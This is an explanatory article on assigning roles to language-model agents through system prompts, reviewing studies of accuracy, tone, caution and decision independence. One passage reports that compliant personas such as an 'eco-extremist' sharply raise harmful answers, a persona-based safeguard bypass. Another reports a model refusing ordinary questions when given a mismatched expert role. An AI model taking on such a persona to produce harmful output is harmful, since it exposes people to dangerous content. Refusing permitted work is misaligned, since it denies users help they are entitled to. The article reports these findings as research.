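# Identity priming: giving language-model agents different roles through the system prompt, and how reliably it works

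## What identity priming is and how it could change an agent's judgement

Identity priming means telling a language model who it is in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, to change how the model behaves. For example, a developer might tell one copy of a model "You are a safety engineer" and another "You are a sceptical reviewer", then give both the same documents. Often the developer wants a second opinion from copies that judge the documents differently, much as a company circulates a plan among departments that care about different things.

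Suppose a company is about to launch a portable battery. Its launch file contains test results for a thousand units, a few of which overheated. The file also includes an estimate of what a month's delay would cost and letters from customers who have already paid. Three copies of the same model review this file and answer the same question, whether to launch or delay. The system prompt describes one copy as a safety engineer, another as a budget officer and the third as a customer advocate.

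That opening text is the *system prompt*. Developers train models to treat it as instructions that hold for the whole conversation and outrank what comes later. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce the usual ranking, which puts the system prompt first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and material the model fetches with tools, such as a web page. So if a reviewer fetches the launch file with a tool, a sentence in it that urges approval should count for less than the role description. An *agent* is a language model that takes decisions or actions over one or more steps, often with tools or alongside other agents, so each of the three reviewers is one. The identity in the system prompt is the agent's *role*, which many papers call a persona.

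A role description can be as short as a job title, or it can include more detail. "You worry more about a missed hazard than about a late launch" is a *trait description*, which describes dispositions and motives but prescribes no action. "Recommend a delay if more than two units overheated" is a *rule of conduct*, which tells the agent what to do in given circumstances. Developers often mix the two, which makes results hard to interpret, because an agent that obeys the rule about overheated units may be following an instruction that would have worked just as well without the engineer role.

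Testing whether a role has any effect also requires a *neutral control*, which is the same agent and task with the role description removed or replaced by text that prescribes no way of acting. For example, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) compared prompts of the form "You are a lawyer" with prompts that contained only the question.

The word "priming" comes from psychology, where it means exposing a person to a word or picture that changes their response to whatever follows, often without their noticing. A system prompt, by contrast, is an open instruction that stays in the model's input until the developer removes it. Findings about priming in people do not carry over to identity priming.

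### How common the practice is

Neumann and colleagues gathered 1,309 system prompts in July 2025 from company publications and popular public code repositories. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports that over 90% of them contain role or identity instructions. However, 1,107 of the prompts came from a single repository of custom chatbots, including one that teaches beginners German, and these chatbots are usually built around a role. Neumann and colleagues describe their sample as indicative. A language model scored the prompts, using a definition broad enough to include "You are a helpful AI assistant". Role text is very common in prompts of this kind, but we can't tell from the count how many developers expect the role to change a judgement.

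Role text looks much smaller when measured by volume. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the words of 407 prompts from 62 vendors by function. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed. Identity and persona took up about 2.9% of the words, and instructions about tools and protocol took up about 58%, rising above 80% in prompts for coding agents and autonomous agents. Their classifier was rough, matching a reference label on 35 of 48 sampled passages. It also assigned each paragraph wholly to its main function, so an identity sentence inside a paragraph about tools was not counted as identity text. Neumann and colleagues scored sentence-sized pieces instead and found role content in over 25% of the pieces in general-purpose prompts and over 40% in single-purpose ones. These results are hard to reconcile, but it seems safe to say that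 a developer can name a role in very few words, and that in prompts for tool-using agents those words sit among many instructions about other things.

People use role prompts for different purposes. The examples that Neumann and colleagues collected include a plain assistant, an accountant for Americans living abroad, a specialist in writing prompts for image generators, and a wellness assistant that must give a funny reply when a user asks who it is. Many of these roles concern subject matter, tone or branding. The launch review is closer to the multi-agent frameworks that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues mention, in which every agent has an occupation, or to the debates in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), in which system prompts made one copy of a model support a proposition and another copy oppose it. In these systems, the developer wants the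 copies to diverge.

### How a role description could reach the decision

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The system prompt is part of that text, so replacing "budget officer" with "safety engineer" changes the input to every later prediction, including the final verdict of "launch" or "delay". Each sentence the agent writes also becomes part of the input. If a review opens with the overheated units, a verdict consistent with that opening becomes more probable. The role can therefore affect the verdict both directly and through the reasoning that precedes it. It could also change the wording of the review without changing the probability of "delay".

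How the words "safety engineer" change those probabilities depends on the model's training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, including the writing and speech of engineers, accountants and campaigners. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. That character is the model's *default persona*, the one it uses when nobody assigns it a role. Two accounts of how assigned roles work differ mainly in which stage they emphasize.

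*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers two metaphors for a conversational model, both of which build on the characters in the training text. In the simple one, the model plays one character. In the more nuanced one, it is a "superposition of simulacra within a multiverse of possible characters", where a simulacrum is a character the model could go on to simulate. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) restates this as a superposition of the characters consistent with the dialogue so far. Shanahan later warned, in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), against imagining a single well-defined character fixed at the start of a conversation. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) applies the idea to prompts. In its account, a role prompt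 makes the model favour the simulacra that suit the task, and a simulacrum includes ways of thinking and processing information as well as a biography and prose style.

The idea can be written as a mixture (the notation is a gloss and does not come from these works):

$$p(y \mid r, m) = \sum_c p(c \mid r, m)\; p(y \mid c, m)$$

Here *r* is the role description, *m* the launch file, *c* a possible character and *y* the recommendation. The role description works by making some characters more probable than others. If this is right, a role should bring with it whatever the training text associates with it, including habits the developer never asked for. A job title alone should leave many different kinds of safety engineer plausible, and a fuller description should reduce the number. Because *m* appears alongside *r* in the formula, the launch file also changes these probabilities. Forty pages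 in the voice of a marketing department may make another character more probable than the engineer the developer named.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, agree that a pretrained model can play many characters but emphasise the one that post-training adds. They gave three open-weight models system prompts for 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and asked 240 questions in every role. They compared the models' internal activity in these roles with their activity when they had no system prompt or one like "Respond as yourself". The roles differed most in how far they were from the default assistant. Bards and ghosts were far from it, while evaluators, reviewers and consultants were close.

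The roles a company would want in a launch review are close to the default assistant. In a test with 50 such roles, including lawyer, researcher and debugger, the models typically took on the job but kept their identity as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a large language model. The safety engineer, the budget officer and the customer advocate are therefore probably one assistant with three sets of instructions, and one should expect them to agree more often than their titles suggest and to miss the same things. The evidence for this shared judgement is thin, though, because what an agent calls itself is a poor guide to how it decides. An agent that calls itself Qwen might still weigh a test result as a debugger would.

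Ko and Geiping provide some indirect support. They used numerical summaries of the text to track 20-turn debates between copies of one model. The conversations began in a shared region and then settled into patterns characteristic of that model, even though the copies had opposing roles. The same thing happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". The roles did not remove the underlying model's influence. But the summaries reflect style and framing as well as content, and the result does not show how either copy would have voted.

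There is also evidence that a role can override the default persona. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant, and they tested this with harmful questions. Their three models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked plainly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when a system prompt cast them as someone likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist. So role text can change what a model does, at least when the role is chosen to produce that behaviour and is much more extreme than, say, a budget officer.

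The two accounts are compatible. In the mixture above, post-training amounts to putting a heavy initial weight on one character, the assistant, and a role description has to move probability away from it. But the accounts lead to different expectations about ordinary professional roles. The role-play account gives some reason to hope that a model told it is a safety engineer will also handle evidence like one, while the default-persona account suggests that the assistant's way of handling evidence will largely survive. Neither account predicts the size of the effect. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues argue that nobody can infer from a prompt's wording how it will change a response. They also point out that a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law could answer many questions alike, which would hide any difference between them.

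### Wording, threshold and weights

Suppose the safety engineer's review does come out differently from the neutral control's. A small model helps to say what kind of difference it is. Let *p* be the probability that the agent recommends a delay. The odds of a delay are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the logarithm of the odds is zero when the agent is equally likely to go either way. Write

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

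where *x*₁ is the number of test units that overheated and *x*₂ is the cost of a month's delay, in units of 100,000 dollars. The *weights* *w*₁ and *w*₂ express how much each piece of information moves the decision when everything else stays constant. Here *w*₂ is negative, since a costly delay counts against delaying. The remaining term, *b*, sets the agent's *threshold*: how readily it recommends a delay whatever the particular information in the file. A higher *b* means a lower bar for delaying.

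A role may change only the wording. For example, the safety engineer may write about hazards and failure modes and the budget officer about carrying costs, while both recommend a delay with the same probability on every possible file. *Role text* is this vocabulary, together with the concerns an agent declares and the viewpoint it claims. When only the role text changes, *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ stay the same, and a manager who reads three reviews that sound different is in effect reading the same opinion three times.

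If the role changes the threshold, the safety engineer recommends delays more readily in every case, even for a battery that never overheated. That may be useful to a company that wants a stricter check, but the agent isn't weighing the evidence as an engineer would, because one more overheated unit shifts the log-odds by exactly as much as it did in the control.

A change in the weights comes closest to what people usually mean by a different perspective. Each overheated unit now counts for more with the safety engineer, or the cost of delay counts for more with the budget officer. When the tests are clean, an engineer whose only change is a larger *w*₁ behaves just like the control. (The customer advocate would need a third term, for the customers who are waiting.)

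These possibilities are easy to confuse. In an invented example, the neutral control has *b* = −1, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −0.5, and the cost of delay is fixed at 200,000 dollars. One version of the safety engineer differs from the control only in its threshold (*b* = 0), and another only in its weight on overheating (*w*₁ = 1.5). The table gives each agent's probability of recommending a delay.

| Units that overheated | Neutral control | Engineer with a changed threshold | Engineer with a changed weight |
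|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Testing only the file with two overheated units would show that the role raises the chance of a delay from 50% to 73%, but not which engineer caused the increase. Telling the engineers apart requires varying the evidence from file to file, which is also how researchers estimate weights.

The weights matter mostly relative to each other. One overheated unit offsets 200,000 dollars of delay cost for the control, and 300,000 for the engineer with the changed weight. If the role had instead doubled *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ together, one unit would still offset 200,000 dollars, and the agent would only have become more confident in the choice it already favoured.

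All this assumes that the agents have the same facts, but agents with tools may gather different ones. If a safety engineer opens the test logs while the budget officer opens the accounts, they will have different values of *x*₁ and *x*₂. Their recommendations could then differ even if their thresholds and weights are identical. A *fixed-evidence test* rules this out by showing every agent the same material and varying only the role description.

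The equation also describes only a single decision. Over a long conversation or task, an agent may gradually lose its assigned role, which researchers call *drift*. In the equation, *b* and the weights would move back towards the control's values. This could happen even while the agent still writes like an engineer.

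## Deciding whether a role can do the job

A developer can add a role with one line of text, so it is easy to add one without deciding what it is for. In the launch review, the company might want a safety engineer to make fewer mistakes about batteries. It might only want a report that reads like an engineer's, or a reviewer who is slower to approve a launch. It might hope that three reviews will raise more considerations than one, or that one copy will catch an error the others missed. Most experiments that use questions with known answers test whether a role reduces mistakes, and their results are mostly negative. There is better evidence that a role changes tone and, with some qualifications, that it makes a model more cautious.

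### More correct answers

The idea that a role improves accuracy gained support in 2023. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) lists several papers from that period that reported gains, including Kong and colleagues and Xu and colleagues on reasoning problems, and Salewski and colleagues on tasks that combine images and text. The reasoning behind the idea resembles the role-play account. Physicists presumably get more physics right than the average writer, so a prompt that makes text by a physicist more probable should also make correct physics more probable.

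Zheng and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, tested this on a large scale. In the revised version, they gave 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, to nine open-weight models from four families. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering many school and university subjects. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with asking the question alone, most made no measurable difference, and a few lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles, and telling a model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than assigning it an identity.

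A developer has to choose a role in advance, and the automatic selection methods that Zheng and colleagues tested, including trained classifiers, often did no better than a random pick. Accuracy rose significantly when they picked the best role for each question in hindsight, but this result is less promising than it looks, because with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some role will often land on the right option by luck.

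Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used harder questions and commercial models in *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two benchmarks. The first was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65% on it. The second was a set of 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The roles in the prompts included "world-class" experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

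On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline for any model. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 percentage points. With this many combinations of role and model, a few odd results should turn up by chance, so this one is weak evidence for using the child role. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant gain from any expert role. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, with modest gains from all five expert roles, including 8.9 points from the engineering expert.

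Matching the expert to the question did not help either. Basil and colleagues compared, for example, physics, mathematics and economics experts on physics questions, and found no significant gain from any degree of match on GPQA Diamond. Given an expert role from an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Roles that imply ignorance often lowered accuracy too. All three did so for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role did so for GPT-4o. Evidently, a role can worsen a model's performance more easily than it can add knowledge.

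Hu and colleagues report that even expert roles can reduce accuracy. In their main MMLU comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a role title of about five tokens, and to 66.3% with a role description of about 150 tokens. They suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that makes it worse at recalling facts.

That explanation may be wrong. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A to D, so the model never wrote out any reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social science questions when its "expert" prompt was a long description of a helpful assistant. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and a model that had only lost access to some facts should not score below that, so the prompt probably disturbed how the model chose a letter. The models were also small, mostly with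 7 to 8 billion parameters.

These experiments give good reason not to expect an expert role to improve factual accuracy. They provide weaker evidence that expert roles generally reduce it. Neither Basil and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested accuracy on a model released in 2026, but the models they tested differ widely in size and training, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a dependable gain.

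The experiments give little support to developers' advice to assign a role, at least as a way to get more correct answers. According to Basil and colleagues, Google's guide for its Vertex AI platform recommends assigning a role, Anthropic's documentation includes the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's materials suggest "You are a world-class Python developer". The advice may still be sound for other purposes, since a title conveys in a few words what kind of document the user wants. The word "expert" probably contributes less than the words "tax analyst".

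### Roles that have nothing to do with the task

Assigning a role may harm a model's performance. Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that assigned personas could change the quality of a model's reasoning on mathematical and logical problems. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) extended that work to agents in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*. They assigned 23 roles defined by gender, race or origin, religion and profession to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The agents then did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a card game, ran operating-system commands and queried databases.

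The largest drop came in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a role and 45.0 as someone "from Africa". Scores on commands and database queries changed much less, typically by 2 to 5 points. Some scores rose. DeepSeek-V3 completed 86% of the household tasks without a role and 90% or 92% under five of the six roles based on race or origin.

Cao and colleagues attribute these shifts to stereotypes that the models absorbed in training, but their design can't separate the effect of stereotypes from the effect of adding messages to the conversation. They assigned each role in an opening user message, followed by a scripted reply in which the model offers to answer questions, and the baseline had neither message. In the card game, 17 of the 18 combinations of model and racial or geographic role scored below the baseline, including "White" for two of the three models, so the drop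 seems at least partly due to the extra messages. A comparison with similar messages that assigned no identity would have helped to settle this. The results also have no error bars, which matters for the smaller changes.

Whatever the cause, biographical detail that is irrelevant to the task can change how well an agent does it, and nobody can predict whether it will help or hurt. If the company's safety engineer doesn't need a nationality or religion, it is better to leave them out of the prompt.

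### Tone and the look of expertise

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the findings on role prompts as mixed. They differ partly because researchers measure different things. A role can change the kind of answer a model writes without increasing the number of correct answers.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from real conversations in which users had asked a chatbot to answer in a role such as cardiologist. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except for the role, and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Six of the eight scored 8 to 20 points higher, on a percentage scale, for expert depth, which includes things like setting priorities and noticing trade-offs and edge cases. Scores for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed.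 The main judge, which graded the answers against a checklist, was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the eight models, but the overall pattern held when the researchers left its answers out.

In one example, a user asked for Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model outlined a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that aggressive fluid treatment could be dangerous after a brain injury. That warning is medical knowledge, so it is an odd effect of a data scientist role. The model already had this knowledge, and the role seems to have prompted a more thorough answer.

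Human graders agreed closely with the model judge about depth, but less about whether an answer contained unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics. These specifics became somewhat more common with a role in most models, an increase that Ji and colleagues traced largely to longer answers. Different model judges gave conflicting results on whether a role made answers more or less correct, so the gain in depth shouldn't be taken as evidence of a gain in accuracy.

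The models became worse at following instructions. Both versions of each request included constraints that a program could check, such as a word count or a list of forbidden words. The share of answers that met all the constraints fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The decline was the same among answers of equal length.

Hu and colleagues found that roles improved format and tone, which appears to contradict this. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and a model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Expert roles raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science, and lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Each category has only ten questions, so differences of this size are unreliable. More importantly, a judge that rewards a professional-looking layout measures something different from a program that counts words. A role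 can produce an email with a subject line and numbered points that still breaks the instruction to stay under 50 words. Ji and colleagues took their roles from users' requests, not system prompts, so the size of the loss may differ for a system prompt. Any developer whose software reads an agent's output should still check for it.

### More or less caution

Roles can make a model more cautious, at least when training has already taught it that kind of caution. Hu and colleagues gave models the role of "safety monitor" and measured how often they refused harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, refusals rose from 53.2% to 70.9% with a long description of the role. The sentence "You are a safety monitor" alone produced about half of that gain. The result with the short prompt is useful evidence that the title itself had an effect,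 because the long description also tells the model to hold firm boundaries, which is close to a rule of conduct.

Two models that had lost their safety training when developers retrained them on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 refused almost none of the requests under any role. A benchmark made up only of attacks also can't distinguish a model that recognises harm better from one that refuses more of everything. In the terms of the launch model, the role may have changed the safety monitor's threshold but not its weights.

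More caution is not always an improvement either. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical language models on triage, which meant deciding whether a patient should stay at home, get routine care or get emergency care. A system prompt gave the models a role, such as "You are an Emergency Department physician". Accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on emergency cases and fell by about 10 on primary-care cases. Across all cases, the two effects largely offset each other.

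A lower threshold for calling something an emergency would produce this pattern, though a change in how the models weighed symptoms could too. Either way, an emergency physician is a poor choice of role for a clinic that mostly sees minor complaints.

Abdullahi and colleagues also compared a "cautious" emergency physician with a "bold" one, counting how often each chose emergency care. With HuatuoGPT-72B, the cautious version chose it slightly more often (72% of cases against 69%), but with MedGemma-27B and one of the smaller models, the bold version chose it more often. Perhaps one model associates "bold" with decisive intervention and another with a willingness to send patients home. A developer who wants fewer missed emergencies would do better to state that goal in the prompt than to rely on the word "cautious".

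### An independent check

A company that asks three specialists for their opinion hopes they will make different mistakes. Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, offer the most direct evidence on whether roles achieve this. They gave GPT-5 the files of 100 patients with gastrointestinal cancer. A hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists, had already decided each patient's treatment. The researchers used separate system prompts to give the model the roles of surgical, medical and radiation oncologist. Two reviewers sorted the recommendations into nine categories, such as surgery or systemic therapy, and compared them with the board's decisions.

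The roles showed clearly in the language, with between 94% and 99% of the answers containing content typical of the assigned specialty. The recommendations differed much less. The surgical and medical oncologists each matched the board in 84 cases and the radiation oncologist in 78, and all three chose the same category in 72. The surgical oncologist also recommended treatment belonging to another specialty in 61% of its answers. Those answers agreed with the board slightly more often than its others did, so the model was perhaps acting as a small tumour board rather than as a surgeon.

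The three roles tended to be wrong on the same cases, which the agreement rates don't show. Their majority vote matched the board in 87 of the 100 cases, and in 11 of the other 13, none of the roles gave the board's answer. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred (0.16 × 0.16 × 0.22 ≈ 0.006). Some overlap is inevitable, because some cases are hard for everyone and the board's decision is not always the only defensible one. But the three roles were far less useful for catching each other's mistakes than three independent specialists would have been.

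The paper's title claims somewhat more than the experiment can establish. The experiment had no condition without a role. The nearest was a prompt that asked GPT-5 to act as the whole board, and its decisions matched the real board's in 83 cases. Most comparisons between the prompts had little statistical power, so they could have missed real differences of a few points. Each role answered each case only once, so the results can't show how many of the 28 disagreements came from the roles and how many would have appeared if the same role had answered twice.

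Stifini and colleagues made the specialists more distinct by using a single prompt that asked for three separate lines of reasoning followed by a consensus. The surgeon strayed into other specialties in 20% of cases instead of 61%, and the three texts became much less alike. However, agreement with the real board was 82%, no better than before. Separating the roles may still help a group of agents raise a wider range of opinions, but that is a different benefit from catching errors.

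### Why a null result on accuracy does not settle the matter

The accuracy benchmarks don't show that roles leave judgement unchanged. A physics question has one correct answer, and a model that knows it has little left to judge. The launch decision requires weighing a risk of injury against the consequences of a delay, and two reviewers who agree on every fact can still disagree about which matters more.

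There is also a mathematical reason. In the model of the launch decision, a small change Δ*b* in the threshold changes the probability *p* of recommending a delay by roughly

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta b$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The same role can therefore change the probability of an answer a lot on a close call but very little on an easy question. In the invented example, the changed threshold mattered most for the file with two overheated units. Few benchmarks would include that file, because it has no agreed answer.

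Suppose they used only the clear cases, counting "launch" as correct for no overheated units and "delay" as correct for four. The neutral control would be right 88% of the time. The engineer would be right 73% of the time on the first file and 95% on the second, an average of 84%. Accuracy would fall by only 4 points, although the engineer recommends a delay 61% of the time and the control 50%. Gains on one kind of case hide losses on the other, much as they did in the triage experiment. Basil and colleagues also found that a role could strongly affect individual questions, in both directions, while the overall score hardly changed.

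None of this proves that a role changes judgement. The tumour-board cases called for judgement, and specialist titles changed few of the recommendations. By contrast, in *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave a simulated surgical department identical case reports, and the agent in charge chose to operate at once in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with an autocratic one and 2% with an avoidant one. Those personas, however, included explicit rules of conduct. A developer who cares about judgement needs to test it directly, on decisions close enough for a role to change them.

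Each aim usually has an alternative to assigning a role. Basil and colleagues recommend working on task-specific instructions, examples and evaluation before adding an expert persona. The experiments rarely compare a role directly with its alternatives, so the last column of the table is based partly on common sense.

| Aim | What a role offers | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | No dependable gain; a mismatched or ignorant role can do harm | Explicit instructions and examples, the missing facts, or a stronger model |
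| A different tone or more expert detail | Often effective, at some cost in following exact instructions | A description of the reader, format and level of detail |
| More or less caution | Can change how readily a model refuses or escalates, sometimes in the wrong direction | An explicit threshold, with the cost of each kind of error |
| A wider range of opinions | Possible, but different wording is not enough | A list of considerations to cover, or different information for each agent |
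| An independent check | Little, because copies of one model share many errors | A different model, separately gathered information, or a human reviewer |

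## Writing the role: job titles, traits and concrete actions

A developer can write a role such as "safety engineer" in anything from a few words to a page of procedure. The role can consist of a job title, a trait description, an intention or rules of conduct. An *intention* names a specific behaviour but presents it as something the agent means to do, so it falls between a trait and a rule. The table shows the safety engineer from the launch review in each form.

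| Form | Text | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | "You are a safety engineer." | What kind of engineer, which findings matter, how much they matter, and what to recommend |
| Trait description | "You worry more about a missed hazard than about a late launch." | What counts as a hazard, how strong the worry is, and whether it changes the recommendation |
| Intention | "When test units overheat, you intend to hold the launch until you know the cause." | What counts as knowing the cause, and how firmly to hold out when a delay is expensive |
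| Rules of conduct | "Read the test results first. Recommend a delay if more than two units overheated." | Reading the file correctly, and every case the rules do not mention |

Of the three, a job title depends most on the model's training. Even a fuller description of an occupation may have little visible effect outside that occupation's field. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues described each role's habits and reasoning to two small models and found that answers to questions from other fields rarely expressed the role fully. A launch file, for example, is partly outside a safety engineer's field because it also contains cost estimates and customers' letters.

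A trait description adds motives, but it also gives the model words to repeat. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, three review tasks with each of eight occupation descriptions. Xu then searched the opening of each answer for words associated with the description, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer. At least one appeared in 16 of 24 answers with a role and in 1 of 24 without. The effect on vocabulary is large, but the test doesn't show whether the reviews reached different conclusions.

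The rule, at the other end of the table, overrides the agent's own weighing of the evidence. An agent that follows it exactly switches its recommendation to "delay" at the third overheated unit, whatever the delay costs. A different rule could set a weight: "Accept up to 300,000 dollars of delay cost for each unit that overheated." This reproduces the trade-off made by the invented engineer with the changed weight, without mentioning an engineer, but the developer has to know the dollar figure.

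In practice, developers mix these forms. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent's personality* includes a "professional" personality that opens with a "focused, formal, and exacting AI Agent" and continues mostly with instructions, including one not to comment on the user's spelling. The guide advises developers to limit personality to how the agent responds, "not what it must do", which would put the rule about overheated units in another part of the system prompt. Separating the description from the rules also makes testing easier, because the developer can delete the description and leave the rules in place.

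### Naming the behaviour

The case for intentions comes from the theory of planned behaviour in psychology, which holds that people's intentions about a specific act predict that act better than their broad personality traits do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in 11 models. The models first answered questions about broad traits, such as whether they saw themselves as cautious, and about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game they were about to play. They then did tasks that measured risk-taking, conformity, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias.

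When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers about specific intentions and attitudes correlated with behaviour at about 0.40 on average, excluding the implicit bias task. For broad traits, the best correlations on the same tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. This is indirect evidence about role writing, since the models produced the statements themselves. But it suggests that, in a model's input, a statement about a particular act is more likely to affect that act than a statement about character is.

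The link often weakened or disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Assigning a persona made the models' answers about themselves more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those answers. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that assigned traits changed self-descriptions as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour. A developer therefore can't check whether a trait description such as "cautious" has changed an agent's behaviour by asking the agent about itself.

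Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, wrote roles that stated an attitude towards risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. Llama 3.3 70B then chose where to forage on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers meant more reward but also more danger from predators. The roles clearly changed its choices. In the second half of the solo trials, the average was 3.1 for the risk-averse role, 4.5 for the neutral one and 7.2 for the risk-seeking one, compared with 4.3 without a role. Okada and colleagues had picked these three from eight versions because they were well separated, so a developer's first attempt might have a weaker effect.

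Telling a model how to act may not be enough if the instruction is vague. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested six models on positions from the board game Ludo with instructions such as "play aggressively" and "play cautiously". Most of the instructions had weak effects. When told to play safely, Claude 3.5 Haiku captured an opponent's piece instead of moving to safety in 88% of the relevant positions, up from 66% under the neutral prompt. The "greedy" role, which named the goal of advancing towards home, had the strongest effects overall, and the paper recommends concrete, measurable instructions. However, the best single result came from a small Qwen model that was told to be aggressive, which is a vague instruction. Each type of position also had only 40 examples, so the results are at best suggestive evidence that concrete instructions work better.

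### The same decisions in three stories

A company with a good role prompt for a battery safety engineer may want to reuse it for a factory inspection, where the same words could have a different effect. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (*The Story Shapes the Agent*, 2026) tested this with three text games that had the same decision structure but different stories. In the games, a school student investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer looks for the cause of an IT fault, and a detective investigates a diamond theft in a mansion.

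Each game has four stages, six locations and seven scenarios. At every turn, the agent chooses from a menu whether to read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It has a limited number of turns and can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the game clears the agent's memory except for its last answer. The agent's choices therefore show how it prefers to gather information.

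The ten roles described styles of learning, such as methodical, sociable or decisive. Each role consisted of a short personality description and a reminder of one or two sentences at every stage. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B each played every scenario three times in every role, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

How the agents gathered information depended far more on the story than on the role. In the IT game, GPT-4o used 58% of its actions for reading and 6% for talking, compared with 24% and 29% in the disease game. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the role did. All three models showed the same tendencies, which Wang and colleagues attribute to associations in the training text, such as between medicine and consultation. Reading more was associated with success in the IT game, but GPT-4o did worse in the disease game when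 it talked more.

The size of that ratio depends on the researchers' choice of roles and stories. Ten learning styles are fairly mild roles, and more extreme ones would probably have explained more. Within a single game, the disease game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the role. That range is more relevant than the ratio to a company that reviews only batteries. A company that compares roles should also keep the task description fixed, since calling the same file an "incident investigation" rather than a "launch review" might change an agent's behaviour more than the role does.

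Wang and colleagues excluded job titles and explicit directives from the ten roles because they expected these to make transfer between stories trivial. Their main experiment therefore doesn't show that "You are a safety engineer" would fail to carry over. However, the task instructions also cast the agent as a student, a support engineer or a detective, depending on the story. Some of the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to the story may therefore come from these titles.

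Wang and colleagues tried explicit directives in a smaller side experiment with GPT-4o. The prompts required at least 60% of actions to be of one kind, such as reading. The required action became more common in eight of nine combinations of directive and game, often by a lot. Its share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games, so the story still mattered. The exception was the testing directive in the mansion game, where they suggest that the detective story had already pushed testing to its limit. But tests made up only about 19% of GPT-4o's actions in that game in the main experiment, so if there was a limit, it probably came from the number of tests available.

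### The consistency index and behavioural anchors

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the role from an agent's behaviour. When it was trained and tested on the same game, it was right about 32% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy fell to 10.4% when they tested it on a different game.

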